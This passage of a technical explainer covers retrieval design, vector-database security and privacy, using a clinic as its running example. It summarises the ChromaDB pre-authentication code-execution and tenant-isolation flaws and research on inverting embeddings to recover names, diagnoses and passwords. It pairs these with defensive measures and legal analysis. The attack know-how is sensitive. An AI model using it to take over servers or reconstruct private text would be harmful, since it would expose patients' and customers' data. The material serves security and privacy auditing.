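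After further training on 700 of the queries, the Qwen3 model had learned those queries perfectly but still found only 6.8 per cent of the relevant documents for the other 300, even though all the answers came from the same 46 documents. The multi-vector model found 99.8 per cent after the same kind of training. Wikum and colleagues measured 52.5 per cent for that model before training, compared with 23.1 in the table above, so its untrained score seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

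One likely cause is dilution, as with the clinic's chunk that mixed nausea and opening hours. A single vector has to represent dozens of unrelated likes, while each query is about only one of them.

Wikum and colleagues found a similar gap on most of 19 other test collections. The calculated query vectors usually found over 95 per cent of the relevant documents, while real encoders rarely found more than half. They note that the way they trained the encoders may explain part of the gap. The clearest exception was TREC-COVID, where a query has 494 relevant documents on average. The calculated vectors found 49 per cent of these with 768 dimensions and 74 per cent with 2,560. This fits the theory's prediction that queries with many relevant documents need more dimensions, although the two encoders also differ in other ways.

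### What the alternatives cost

If a search system misses relevant documents, its builder can use longer vectors, store several vectors per document, add keyword search, or have a slower model reread and reorder the top results. The table estimates the storage and computation each option needs for a million documents of 300 tokens, with 4 bytes per number and no compression. The estimates assume an eight-token query, 128 numbers per token for the multi-vector model, and a keyword index that stores 100 different words per document at 8 bytes each.

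| Design | Storage | Work per query |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, 768 dimensions | 3.1 GB | 768 multiplications per document compared |
| One vector, 4,096 dimensions | 16.4 GB | 4,096 multiplications per document compared |
| One vector per token | 154 GB | 307,200 multiplications per document compared |
| Keyword index, in addition to vectors | about 0.8 GB | Looking up the documents that contain each query word |
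| Reranking the top 100, in addition to vectors | None beyond the texts | 100 runs of a second model |

Storage and comparison time grow in proportion to a vector's length, but the improvement in retrieval varies between encoders. On LIMIT, lengthening the vectors from 768 to 4,096 numbers raised Promptriever's recall in the top 100 from 8.7 to 18.9 per cent, but Qwen3 Embedding's only from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives a formula relating retrieval quality to both vector length and model size. Builders still have to test the effect on their own collection, which is easier with an encoder that had Matryoshka training.

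**Several vectors per document.** A multi-vector model compares each query token with every token in the document, keeps the highest dot product and adds up the results:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For "who likes apples?", the token "apples" needs only one close match, and the person's other likes don't dilute that match. Theory also favours using multiple vectors. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs relevance patterns for which single-vector representations must be exponentially larger than multi-vector ones. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) examines whether one long vector with as many numbers in total could do the same job, a question earlier comparisons had left open.

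However, a proof about extreme patterns may have little bearing on ordinary searches. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* also includes a shopping benchmark. Five-dimensional single vectors exist that would rank its results perfectly, but current single-vector encoders struggle with it and multi-vector models do considerably better, so here too the difficulty lies in learning the vectors. The main drawback of multi-vector models is the size of the store, which in the table's example is 50 times as large as with 768-dimensional vectors. Scoring a document also takes 400 times as many multiplications.

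**Keyword search.** Running BM25 alongside the vector search, a combination called hybrid search, is the addition that needs the fewest extra resources. BM25 is good at matching names, product codes and drug names, but it depends on exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked in the small LIMIT documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's recall fell by more than 89 per cent and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9 per cent. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector encoders.

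The software also has to merge the two rankings. A common method scores each document 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A document that ranks first by keywords and 40th by vectors then gets 0.026, while one that ranks fifth by keywords and sixth by vectors gets 0.031. Merging can therefore push an exact match down, so the builder may need to give one list more weight.

A reranker, which rereads the top results of a first search, isn't subject to the limits on single vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small version in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. But a reranker can only find documents that the first search retrieved. On the full dataset, Promptriever's top 100 results contained just 18.9 per cent of the relevant documents, compared with 93.6 per cent for BM25. Reranking also slows down every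 search. If the model takes 10 milliseconds per passage, reading 100 passages one after another adds a second.

To choose between these options, the clinic could write about a hundred realistic questions, including some whose answers draw on two unrelated documents, and mark every document needed to answer each one. If the needed documents are in the top 100 search results but ranked too low, a reranker is the obvious remedy. If they are missing from the top 100, the clinic should try keyword search first, because it is cheap, then longer vectors, and pay for a multi-vector store only if neither works well enough.

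## Storing, sharing and deleting vectors

Comparing a query with ten million vectors of 768 numbers takes about 7.7 billion multiplications, and the vectors fill 31 GB. A vector database uses an index to reduce the computation and compression to save space. Removing a vector from the most common kind of index is awkward, so databases often hide deleted vectors but leave them on disk.

### A search through linked points

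That index is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in 2016. Each stored vector is a point with links to a few of its near neighbours. A search starts at a fixed point and keeps moving to the linked point closest to the query, until no linked point is closer than the current one.

Here are eight points in two dimensions, with their straight-line distances from two queries. All eight are in the bottom layer. A and D are also in an upper layer, where a link joins them directly.

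| Point | Position | Links in the bottom layer | Distance from query (8, 2) | Distance from query (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B | 8.25 | 8.60 |
| B | (1, 2) | A, C | 7.00 | 6.71 |
| C | (3, 1) | B, D | 5.10 | 5.66 |
| D | (5, 2) | C, E | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| E | (7, 1) | D, F, G | 1.41 | 4.00 |
| F | (8, 3) | E, H | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| G | (9, 1) | E | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| H | (8, 5) | F | 3.00 | 1.00 |

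For the query at (8, 2), the search goes as follows:

1. It starts at A in the upper layer. D is much closer to the query, so it moves there.
2. D has no other links in the upper layer. The search drops to the bottom layer, compares C with E, and moves to E.
3. From E it compares F with G and moves to F.
4. F's other neighbour, H, is farther away. The search stops and returns F, which is correct.

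The search calculated seven of the eight distances, so it saved almost nothing. The saving is still modest with 1,000 vectors. *Ghost Vectors*, a preprint on deletion (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), reports 673 distance calculations per query at that size in FAISS, a search library from Meta. But the work grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so a search of millions of vectors can skip nearly all of them.

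The upper layers let the search cover long distances in few steps. The database chooses each new vector's highest layer at random. With a common setting, about one vector in 16 reaches the second layer and one in 256 reaches the third. To add a vector, the database searches for its nearest neighbours and links it to those it finds.

For the query at (7, 5), the search misses the nearest point, H. It arrives at D, finds that C and E are both farther from the query, and stops. HNSW therefore keeps a list of the closest points found so far and explores from each of them. With a list of two, it would continue from E to F and then find H. The builder chooses the length of the list. A longer one finds more of the true neighbours but takes more time.

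D is also the only point that connects A, B and C to the rest of the graph. If the database erased D, a search starting at A could never reach E, F, G or H. To remove D properly, the database has to link D's neighbours to each other, which is slow in a large graph. It is much easier to mark D as deleted, keep following links through it, and leave it out of the results.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

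Scalar quantization, the simplest form of compression, stores each number in 8 bits instead of 32. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the database divides that range into 255 equal steps. The number 0.36 becomes step 173, which decodes as 0.357. Product quantization cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a list of typical pieces, usually 256 of them. A vector of 768 numbers cut into 32 pieces then takes 32 bytes instead of 3,072. The crudest method keeps only the sign of each number, which takes 96 bytes for the same vector.

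Compression slightly changes the distances between vectors, so many systems search the compressed vectors and then recheck the best candidates with the full ones. These systems still keep the full vectors on disk, where a thief could copy them.

Compressed vectors can still reveal some of the original text. Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, an embedding inversion program, to try to reconstruct texts from compressed and uncompressed vectors. They scored the results from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The scores were 0.207 for uncompressed vectors, 0.193 for 8-bit numbers, 0.162 for product quantization and 0.123 for signs alone.

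The baseline for these scores is about 0.073 rather than zero. The program still scored that much by writing fluent guesses after the team had added enough noise to destroy almost all of the vector. Above that baseline, product quantization kept about two thirds of the recoverable overlap, and storing only the signs kept more than a third. Compressing vectors is useful for other reasons, but it is not a good way to keep the text secret.

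### Permission checks before and after the search

The clinic needs a filter to keep patients from seeing its internal note about the overdose, and the software can apply it before or after the search.

Filtering after the search is easy to build. The database finds the nearest vectors, and the software drops those that the user may not see. But this can leave too few results. Suppose a patient may see 1,000 of the clinic's 100,000 passages. If permission is unrelated to subject, a search for the five nearest leaves an average of 0.05 results, and the software would have to fetch about 500 to return five. The number of results can also reveal information about hidden passages. A patient who types "nurse gave too much metformin" and gets two results instead of the usual five can guess that three hidden passages are close to those words. By varying the words, they could work out roughly what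 the passages are about.

Filtering first avoids this, because forbidden vectors never take up places in the results. However, it can leave the search stuck in the graph. If a user may see only A, C, F and H in the example, a search that ignores all other points is stuck at A, whose only neighbour in the bottom layer is B. A database can solve this by letting the search pass through forbidden points but collect only permitted ones. If the permitted set is small, the database can also skip the graph and compare the query with every permitted vector, which gives an exact result. For the patient's 1,000 permitted vectors, this takes 768,000 multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

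When customers share an index, every query needs that filter. If a programmer forgets it once, a search by one company can return another company's contracts, even if the person searching doesn't know they exist. A separate index for each customer is safer, but it uses more memory and takes more work to manage, and the server must still check who may open which index.

The filter should take the user's identity from the login, never from a field that the user or the language model fills in. Permission labels also go out of date. If a manager restricts a file in the shared folder, the copy of the label in the vector database stays the same until something updates it.

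To test the access filter, an auditor can log in as a patient and search for an exact sentence from an internal document. The sentence's cosine similarity with the stored passage should be close to 1, so the passage will appear near the top of the results if the filter fails. The auditor should repeat the test through every interface the database offers, including old ones.

### The flaws in ChromaDB

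ChromaDB is an open-source vector database that developers download about 13 million times a month. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) disclosed on May 18 that an attacker without an account could take over ChromaDB's Python server. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45829 in the public register of vulnerabilities.

A request to create a collection can name the encoder for the server to use. The server downloads that encoder from Hugging Face, a public site for models, and a setting in the same request lets it run code supplied with the model. The Python server did all this before checking the login. An attacker without a login could therefore name their own model and take control of the server process, with access to its keys and all the data on its disk, even though the server then returned an error.

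HiddenLayer, the security firm where Tonglet works, first reported the flaw to Chroma on February 17 and tried three more times by April 16, but got no answer. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* adds that an independent researcher claims to have reported the flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply. On June 29, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed releases 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected and named no fixed version.

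Tonglet advises operators to use ChromaDB's other server, which is written in Rust and does not have this flaw, or to let only trusted machines connect. He found that 73 per cent of the ChromaDB servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek reported that 73 per cent were "affected", which overstates his finding because some of them may run the Rust server.

The Rust server has a different one. On June 12, HiddenLayer published five more advisories, and four of them concern the separation between customers:

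- HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes how a logged-in user of the Python server who has the identifier of another customer's collection can read, change or delete its contents. A HiddenLayer advisory of the same title reports the same flaw in the Rust server.
- The built-in role check tests whether a user has permission to read, but not whose data the permission covers, according to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026). The examples in ChromaDB's official documentation all use this check.
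- An older interface, V1, never tells the permission check which customer's data a request concerns, and operators can't switch it off, as HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains.

The fifth, HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026), shows that a logged-in user with permission to change a collection can run code through the same model-loading route, so moving the login check to the right place would not be enough. Hadrian, another security firm, proposes that the server also remove the dangerous setting from requests.

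A version number alone doesn't show whether a system is exposed. According to *CVE-2026-45832*, Red Hat's assessment of the V1 flaw, the company's AI products include a vulnerable version of ChromaDB but do not run its Python server by default.

All these flaws could have occurred in software that doesn't use vectors. Putting checks in the wrong order and forgetting customer filters have been common programming mistakes for decades, and the usual remedies are updates, firewalls, and tests of every route to the data. The code execution flaw is more typical of AI software, because loading a model can mean running a program, but it doesn't depend on the vectors' positions. The weaknesses specific to vectors are that a search can return someone else's document just because it is similar to the query, that people can learn something about a text from its vector alone, and that an index may need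 its deleted entries to find the remaining ones.

Some operators require no login at all, so attackers don't even need these flaws. In 2026 the security company Intruder examined a million exposed services on about two million hosts and described the results in The Hacker News. It found many AI systems running with their default settings, which often leave authentication off. Of more than 5,200 servers for Ollama, a program that runs language models, 31 per cent answered a test message without requiring a login. Intruder sells scans of this kind. Its article illustrates the habit of leaving AI systems open, but doesn't count vector databases separately.

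### Signing vectors to detect changes

Someone who gets write access through such a flaw can move a vector to any position, and nobody looking at the numbers would notice. Stored vectors can also hide data unrelated to their text and still work normally in searches.

A digital signature makes changes to a vector detectable. After the encoder produces the vector, a separate program computes a signature from its numbers and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the numbers haven't changed, but can't use that key to produce a valid signature for different ones. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports on VectorPin, an open-source tool that signs each embedding when it is created.

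The signature should also cover the record's identifier, its text, its permission labels and the name of the encoder. Otherwise an attacker could leave the leaflet's vector untouched and attach false text to it, or copy a valid vector and signature to another record. Compression changes the vector's numbers, so the software must either sign the compressed version or keep the original for checking the signature.

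A signature does not show whether the original text was truthful. If an attacker submits a false leaflet through the normal upload form, the system will embed and sign it like any other. The private key also has to be inaccessible from the database server, or an intruder there can sign their own changes.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested whether deleted vectors really disappear. They used the encoder gtr-t5-base to turn the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles into vectors, stored them in a database, and deleted 500 of them. They then assumed an attacker who could read the database's files, for instance from a stolen backup, and knew which encoder the system used.

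| Product | What the team found | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Queries no longer returned the records, but the team extracted all 500 vectors from the index, practically unchanged | Direct evidence |
| FAISS, HNSW index | The index has no delete function, and the team read all 5,000 vectors | Direct evidence, though the index never claimed to delete anything |
| Weaviate 1.26.6 | The files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion; the team could not extract vectors | Weak, since a database that cleans up later might also grow at first |

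The team did not test Pinecone or Qdrant, two other widely used products, although the paper says Pinecone handles deletion the same way. The study is a single preprint from June 2026, and it reports no test of how long deleted vectors survive in a database that people keep writing to.

The harm a surviving vector can do depends on what a thief can read from it. On 98 biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5 per cent of the persons' names and 46.4 per cent of the places. Some of these could be lucky guesses by a program that writes plausible biographies, or names that also occur in other records. The researchers therefore looked at 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one name or place from 9 of them.

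The program recovered 49.9 per cent of surnames and 28.0 per cent of diagnoses from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care records, with a ROUGE-L score of about 0.005. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the program's training on text like Wikipedia's. The score rose to 0.232 after further training on medical text, including some of the real notes, and with a more thorough search for wording. The percentages they report for this test are consistent with a sample of as few as 20 notes, so I would treat the result only as a sign that improvement is possible.

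The paper also claims that the thief doesn't need to know the encoder, but its evidence for this is poor. The team reconstructed texts from gtr-t5-base vectors, then used three other encoders to measure how similar these texts were to the originals. This doesn't test whether the program can reconstruct text from another encoder's vectors. When the team tried the program on vectors from OpenAI, the ROUGE-L was 0.020.

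A thief with the right program could process a million records in about eight and a half hours on one graphics card, since one pass took 30.7 milliseconds per record and achieved almost the full quality. A second proposed attack, which detects deleted points by timing searches, seems much less practical because truly removing the points saved only 1.5 microseconds per query, far less than ordinary network delays.

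An auditor can check whether a particular product erases deleted vectors by storing a test record with a known vector, deleting it, and searching the database's files for that vector immediately and again after the product's regular clean-up. This test doesn't require inverting the vector.

### Encrypting a vector and destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids rebuilding the graph. Each user has an encryption key. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors in place and destroys the key. Without the key, the result looks like random numbers, and better inversion programs will not change that. For 500 vectors, this took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index.

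The method works only if the key is permanently erased. The team warns that SQLite, a small database that many programs use, leaves deleted keys in unused parts of its file, just as it can leave deleted vectors. Keys therefore belong in a separate service or in special hardware. Hiding vectors with a secret rotation failed for a related reason. A thief who found the rotation in the server's configuration could undo it.

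Copies made earlier are a harder problem. If the system encrypts a vector only at deletion, last week's backup still contains the readable version. The paper scores rebuilding the index as a complete failure because an attacker might have copied the files first, but it acknowledges near the end that its own method has the same weakness. To cover backups, the clinic would have to encrypt vectors from the moment it stores them, keep the keys elsewhere, and never back up the two together. Destroying a key would then make every copy unreadable. The server would still have to decrypt live vectors in memory to search them, so an intruder who controls the running server could read them.

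One key per user works well when a patient wants everything removed. If the patient wants only one document removed, the system must first move that patient's other documents to a new key. The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph as random points, and in the team's test the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4 per cent. The database still has to repair the graph eventually.

The system also issues a signed record of each deletion. The record is useful to an auditor, but it proves only that the operator reported a deletion at that time, not that nobody kept a copy of the key.

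### Embeddings under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention embeddings, but it defines personal data as any information, in whatever form, relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under its recitals, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

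The clinic stores the vector of a patient's letter with an identifier that leads back to the patient, so the vector relates to a person the clinic can identify, even if no one can invert the vector.

An outside company that holds only the vectors is a harder case. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for every holder in every case. It depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. A hosting company could argue that it has no such means, but that argument is weak if it can recover names from a quarter of biographies with a free program, and it gets weaker as inversion improves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a similar approach to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only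 if the likelihood of extracting such data from it is insignificant. The opinion applies to stored vectors only by analogy.

If the vectors are personal data, the clinic may have to report their theft to the authority, normally within 72 hours. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay". The right has exceptions, and a clinic often has a legal duty to keep medical records for years. The regulation doesn't define erasure in technical terms.

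The GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary and makes the operator responsible for demonstrating compliance. An operator who knows that the index still contains a readable vector after deletion would have trouble demonstrating that, even if no query returns the vector. The same applies to the stored passage and to any answer in a semantic cache that repeats its content. Chakraborttii and colleagues write that the Board's Guidelines 05/2019 require erasure to be verifiable and irreversible, but those guidelines deal with removing results from search engines, so the GDPR's own text is a better basis for a rule about database files.

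## Testing whether a stolen vector gives back its text

Vec2Text, the program that recovered names from deleted vectors, has to solve a search problem. A thief has a stolen vector e and wants the text behind it. If φ(x) is the vector that the encoder computes for a text x, the best reconstruction is the text whose vector has the highest cosine with e:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

The thief can't try every text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens, and a computer testing a billion a second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year.

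Trying every possible text becomes practical when the thief knows the pattern of the text. If every note in the clinic's database has the form "[name] has been diagnosed with [disease]", then 10,000 names and 1,000 diseases make 10 million candidates. A graphics card that embeds 1,000 short texts a second would embed them all in under three hours.

For other texts, the thief needs a way to improve a bad guess. Access to the encoder helps, because similar texts have similar vectors, and it also lets the thief recognise success. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, which introduced Vec2Text, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) assume that a guess is the original text if the cosine similarity between its vector and the stolen one is exactly 1. They found no evidence in their experiments that different texts with near-identical vectors cause problems.

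*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares published inversion attacks and concludes that all of them need either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Someone with access to the encoder can make such pairs by embedding public text.

### From loose words to sentences

Early attacks recovered words without their order. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered 50 to 70 per cent of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. A thief might learn that a text contained "nurse", "called" and "patient", but not who called whom.

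Li, Xu and Song generated whole sentences from their vectors in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023). They put the vector in place of the first token of a language model's input and trained the model to write out the original sentence. Their example was a sentence about an environmental activist who loves plants and hiking. All five reconstructions, one for each encoder, included the love of plants, and three included the hiking and the activism. Two older methods produced mostly punctuation and words such as "the".

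When Morris and colleagues tried both approaches on 32-token passages, neither reproduced any of them exactly.

### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

Vec2Text also uses a language model to write a text from a vector, but it treats the result as a draft:

1. One model, the inverter, writes a guess from the stolen vector.
2. The program sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its vector.
3. Another model, the corrector, receives the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess.
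4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new guess, up to 50 times in the original tests.

Both models are versions of T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. T5 works on sequences of token vectors, so a small added network first converts each embedding into 16 stand-in tokens. Morris and colleagues trained the inverter for the encoder GTR-base (the gtr-t5-base of the deletion study) on 5 million Wikipedia passages and their vectors. They then trained the corrector to turn the inverter's guesses into the true passages.

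The difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector gives the corrector a direction as well as a distance. For example, the stolen vector might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), from "Metformin may cause nausea", and the current guess might be "side effects of metformin", at (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their cosine of 0.96 measures only how close the guess is, while the difference, (−0.2, 0.2, 0), also gives the direction to move. The corrector learned in training which changes of wording tend to move the vector that way.

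After 50 rounds, the corrector got 52.0 per cent of texts exactly right, while a version that wasn't given the vectors of its own guesses got 4.2 per cent. The first guess made little difference. After 20 rounds, the corrector got 51.6 per cent exactly right when it started from the inverter's guess and 50.0 per cent when it started from random tokens.

A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so the program can also follow several at once. With a search width of eight, it keeps eight guesses, writes eight corrections of each, embeds all 64 and keeps the eight closest to the stolen vector. Fifty rounds take about 3,200 queries to the encoder. At 32 tokens per query, they cost about one cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's encoder.

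In one example, the stolen vector comes from a Wikipedia sentence about the artist Nabo Gass. The table lists the details in each guess.

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Description | Cosine with the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
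| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

All four guesses have the right name. By round 3 every fact is correct and only the comma after "August" is missing, but that guess still fails the exact-match test.

### How much it recovers

Token F1 is less strict than exact match and ignores word order. If p is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original, and r is the share of the original's tokens that occur in the reconstruction, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r). The table gives the results on texts from the same collections as the training data, with token F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

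| Encoder and texts | Average tokens | Exact match, 1 correction | Exact match, 50 corrections | Exact match, 50 with wider search | Final token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages of up to 32 tokens | 31.8 | 5.2% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages of up to 128 tokens | 80.9 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 84 |

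(The 40.6 per cent here and the 52.0 per cent in the feedback experiment seem to describe the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Only 8 per cent of the longer passages are recovered exactly, but the final reconstructions share most of their words with the originals. That may be enough for someone looking for a name or a diagnosis.

Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The database contains no real names, so they used a version with fake names inserted. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of the full names, compared with 11 per cent for the inverter alone, and it recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly. Some of the failures are still revealing, such as the surname "Arntson" recovered as "Arpson", which a colleague of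 that person would probably recognise.

Chakraborttii and colleagues used the same encoder but recovered almost nothing from intensive-care records, which they attributed to the program having been trained on text like Wikipedia's. That can't be the whole explanation, because Morris and colleagues had also trained their model on Wikipedia. Morris and colleagues cut their notes to 32 tokens, which may have made them much easier to reconstruct.

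### What a later team could repeat

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the main experiments using the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0 per cent of the Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 92.0 per cent in the original, and 8.1 per cent of the longer web passages, compared with 8.0 per cent.

They could not check the 60.9 per cent figure, because Morris and colleagues never released the model for 32-token texts from ada-002. The released ada-002 model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8 per cent of the 32-token passages. Both released models worked best on texts of the maximum length they were trained on. Testing with a model trained for the wrong length can therefore make vectors look much safer than they are.

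Results on other collections were mixed. For short questions from the website Quora, token F1 was 98.5, compared with 98.6 originally. For a biomedical collection, it was 42.7 instead of 59.5. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used different versions of the model, and note that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts.

They also tried passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of difficulty. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones (such as "sandy13"), 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, for reasons that remain unclear. Each vector represented a password alone, so the test doesn't show how often the attack would recover a password from the vector of a longer support message. A thief could also find many easy passwords without Vec2Text, by embedding a list of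 common ones and comparing the results with the stolen vectors.

### Newer commercial encoders

OpenAI has released newer encoders since ada-002. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, using at most five corrections and no wider search. The table shows how often the recovered text matched the original exactly.

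| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 92 per cent, as the results for GTR-base show. Both studies attacked this encoder's vectors of Wikipedia text, but Morris and colleagues got 92.0 per cent and Elaasar and Lopes got 9.0. Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds, a wider search and a model trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages. Elaasar and Lopes stopped after five rounds, followed a single chain and used a model trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while their test texts were probably around 15 to 20 tokens long. Their matching rule ignores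 capital letters and some differences in spacing, which makes a match slightly easier. But most of the differences weaken their attack, so a more persistent thief would probably recover more than the table suggests.

The health-related prompts may be unusually easy to recover. Elaasar and Lopes selected them by keyword from a public collection of instructions, and many may share stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". A language model can fill in such phrases with little information from the vector. The study had no control to measure how much of the recovered text came from this kind of guessing, and none of the prompts were patient records.

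The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain. The team trained each attack only once, and the inverter they selected for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small came from step 136,772 of training, compared with step 34,194 for GTR-base. The higher score for text-embedding-3-small may be partly due to a better-trained attack.

Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, but a thief has to train it only once. One card then took about 55 minutes to process 800 texts, or about four seconds each.

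### Inversion without training for each encoder

A thief may not need that training. According to *ALGEN* (2025), Li and colleagues' earlier attack used 100,000 text–vector pairs, and Vec2Text used 1 to 5 million. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) introduced ZSinvert in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. It works on a new encoder without any pairs from that encoder.

In ZSinvert, an ordinary language model suggests likely next tokens. The program embeds each partial text and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector, then extends each by another token. When it has a full text, it prompts the language model for similar sentences and searches again. A separate correction model combines the attempts into a final version. The team trained the correction model once, in ten minutes, on reconstructions from a single encoder, and it also improved the results for three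 other encoders.

Token F1 on 32-token web passages was between 50 and 60, well below Vec2Text's scores on texts of that length. Each passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics card.

The team also embedded the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. For every encoder, the answer was yes more than 80 per cent of the time. This test is lenient, because a correct guess at the subject could be enough to pass. But some garbled reconstructions did contain specific facts. One, of an email about someone's promotion to "MD", was ungrammatical but included the promotion, the congratulations and the title.

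### Longer texts

Longer texts are harder to recover in full because the size of the vector is fixed. In Morris and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar collections, token F1 was 98.6 for questions averaging 16 tokens, 86.1 for passages averaging 72, and 51.5 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens.

Text reconstructed from a vector keeps the original's topic better than its wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed texts from the vector of the last token inside a language model. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words match the original, fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 128-token texts and stayed there at 256 tokens. A score for recovering the topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens. These vectors came from a model that generates text, so results may differ for a search encoder.

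In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. They used a small network to connect a search encoder's vectors to an eight-billion-parameter language model, then trained the combination on about 190,000 abstracts. The cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and reconstructed abstracts averaged 0.87, compared with 0.70 for Vec2Text without further training and 0.77 for Vec2Text with further training on the abstracts.

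A high cosine doesn't show that the drug, dose or number of patients is right. A score of 0.87 is also hard to interpret without the typical score for two unrelated trials. The study supports the narrower claim that a single vector can retain much of the content of a page-long text.

Splitting documents into chunks may make the thief's task easier. When Ondov and colleagues gave Vec2Text a separate vector for each section of an abstract and joined the results, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.82. Vector databases usually store documents this way. If the chunks overlap, the thief also gets two vectors for the sentences at each boundary. Choosing short chunks to improve search may therefore make inversion easier, so an audit should use the real system's chunk size.

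### Guessing one fact, or whether a text is present

A thief may need only one fact about each text, such as whether a letter concerns diabetes. In attribute inference, the thief trains a classifier on vectors whose attribute is known and applies it to the stolen ones. Song and Raghunathan found that a handful of labelled vectors was enough to identify attributes such as a text's author. A thief with access to the encoder can make labelled examples for many attributes by embedding texts they have written or collected.

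Ondov and colleagues provide more recent, indirect evidence. They used simple classifiers to find directions in the embedding space for the age and sex of a trial's participants. When they moved a vector along one of these directions, the generated abstract changed to match. This suggests that such attributes are easy to read from the vectors, although the experiment concerned groups in published trials, not individual patients.

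Accuracy alone can exaggerate the leak. If 90 per cent of the clinic's letters have nothing to do with diabetes, a program that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time without seeing any vectors. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends counting only the improvement the vectors provide over such a guess. For a classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, that improvement is two percentage points.

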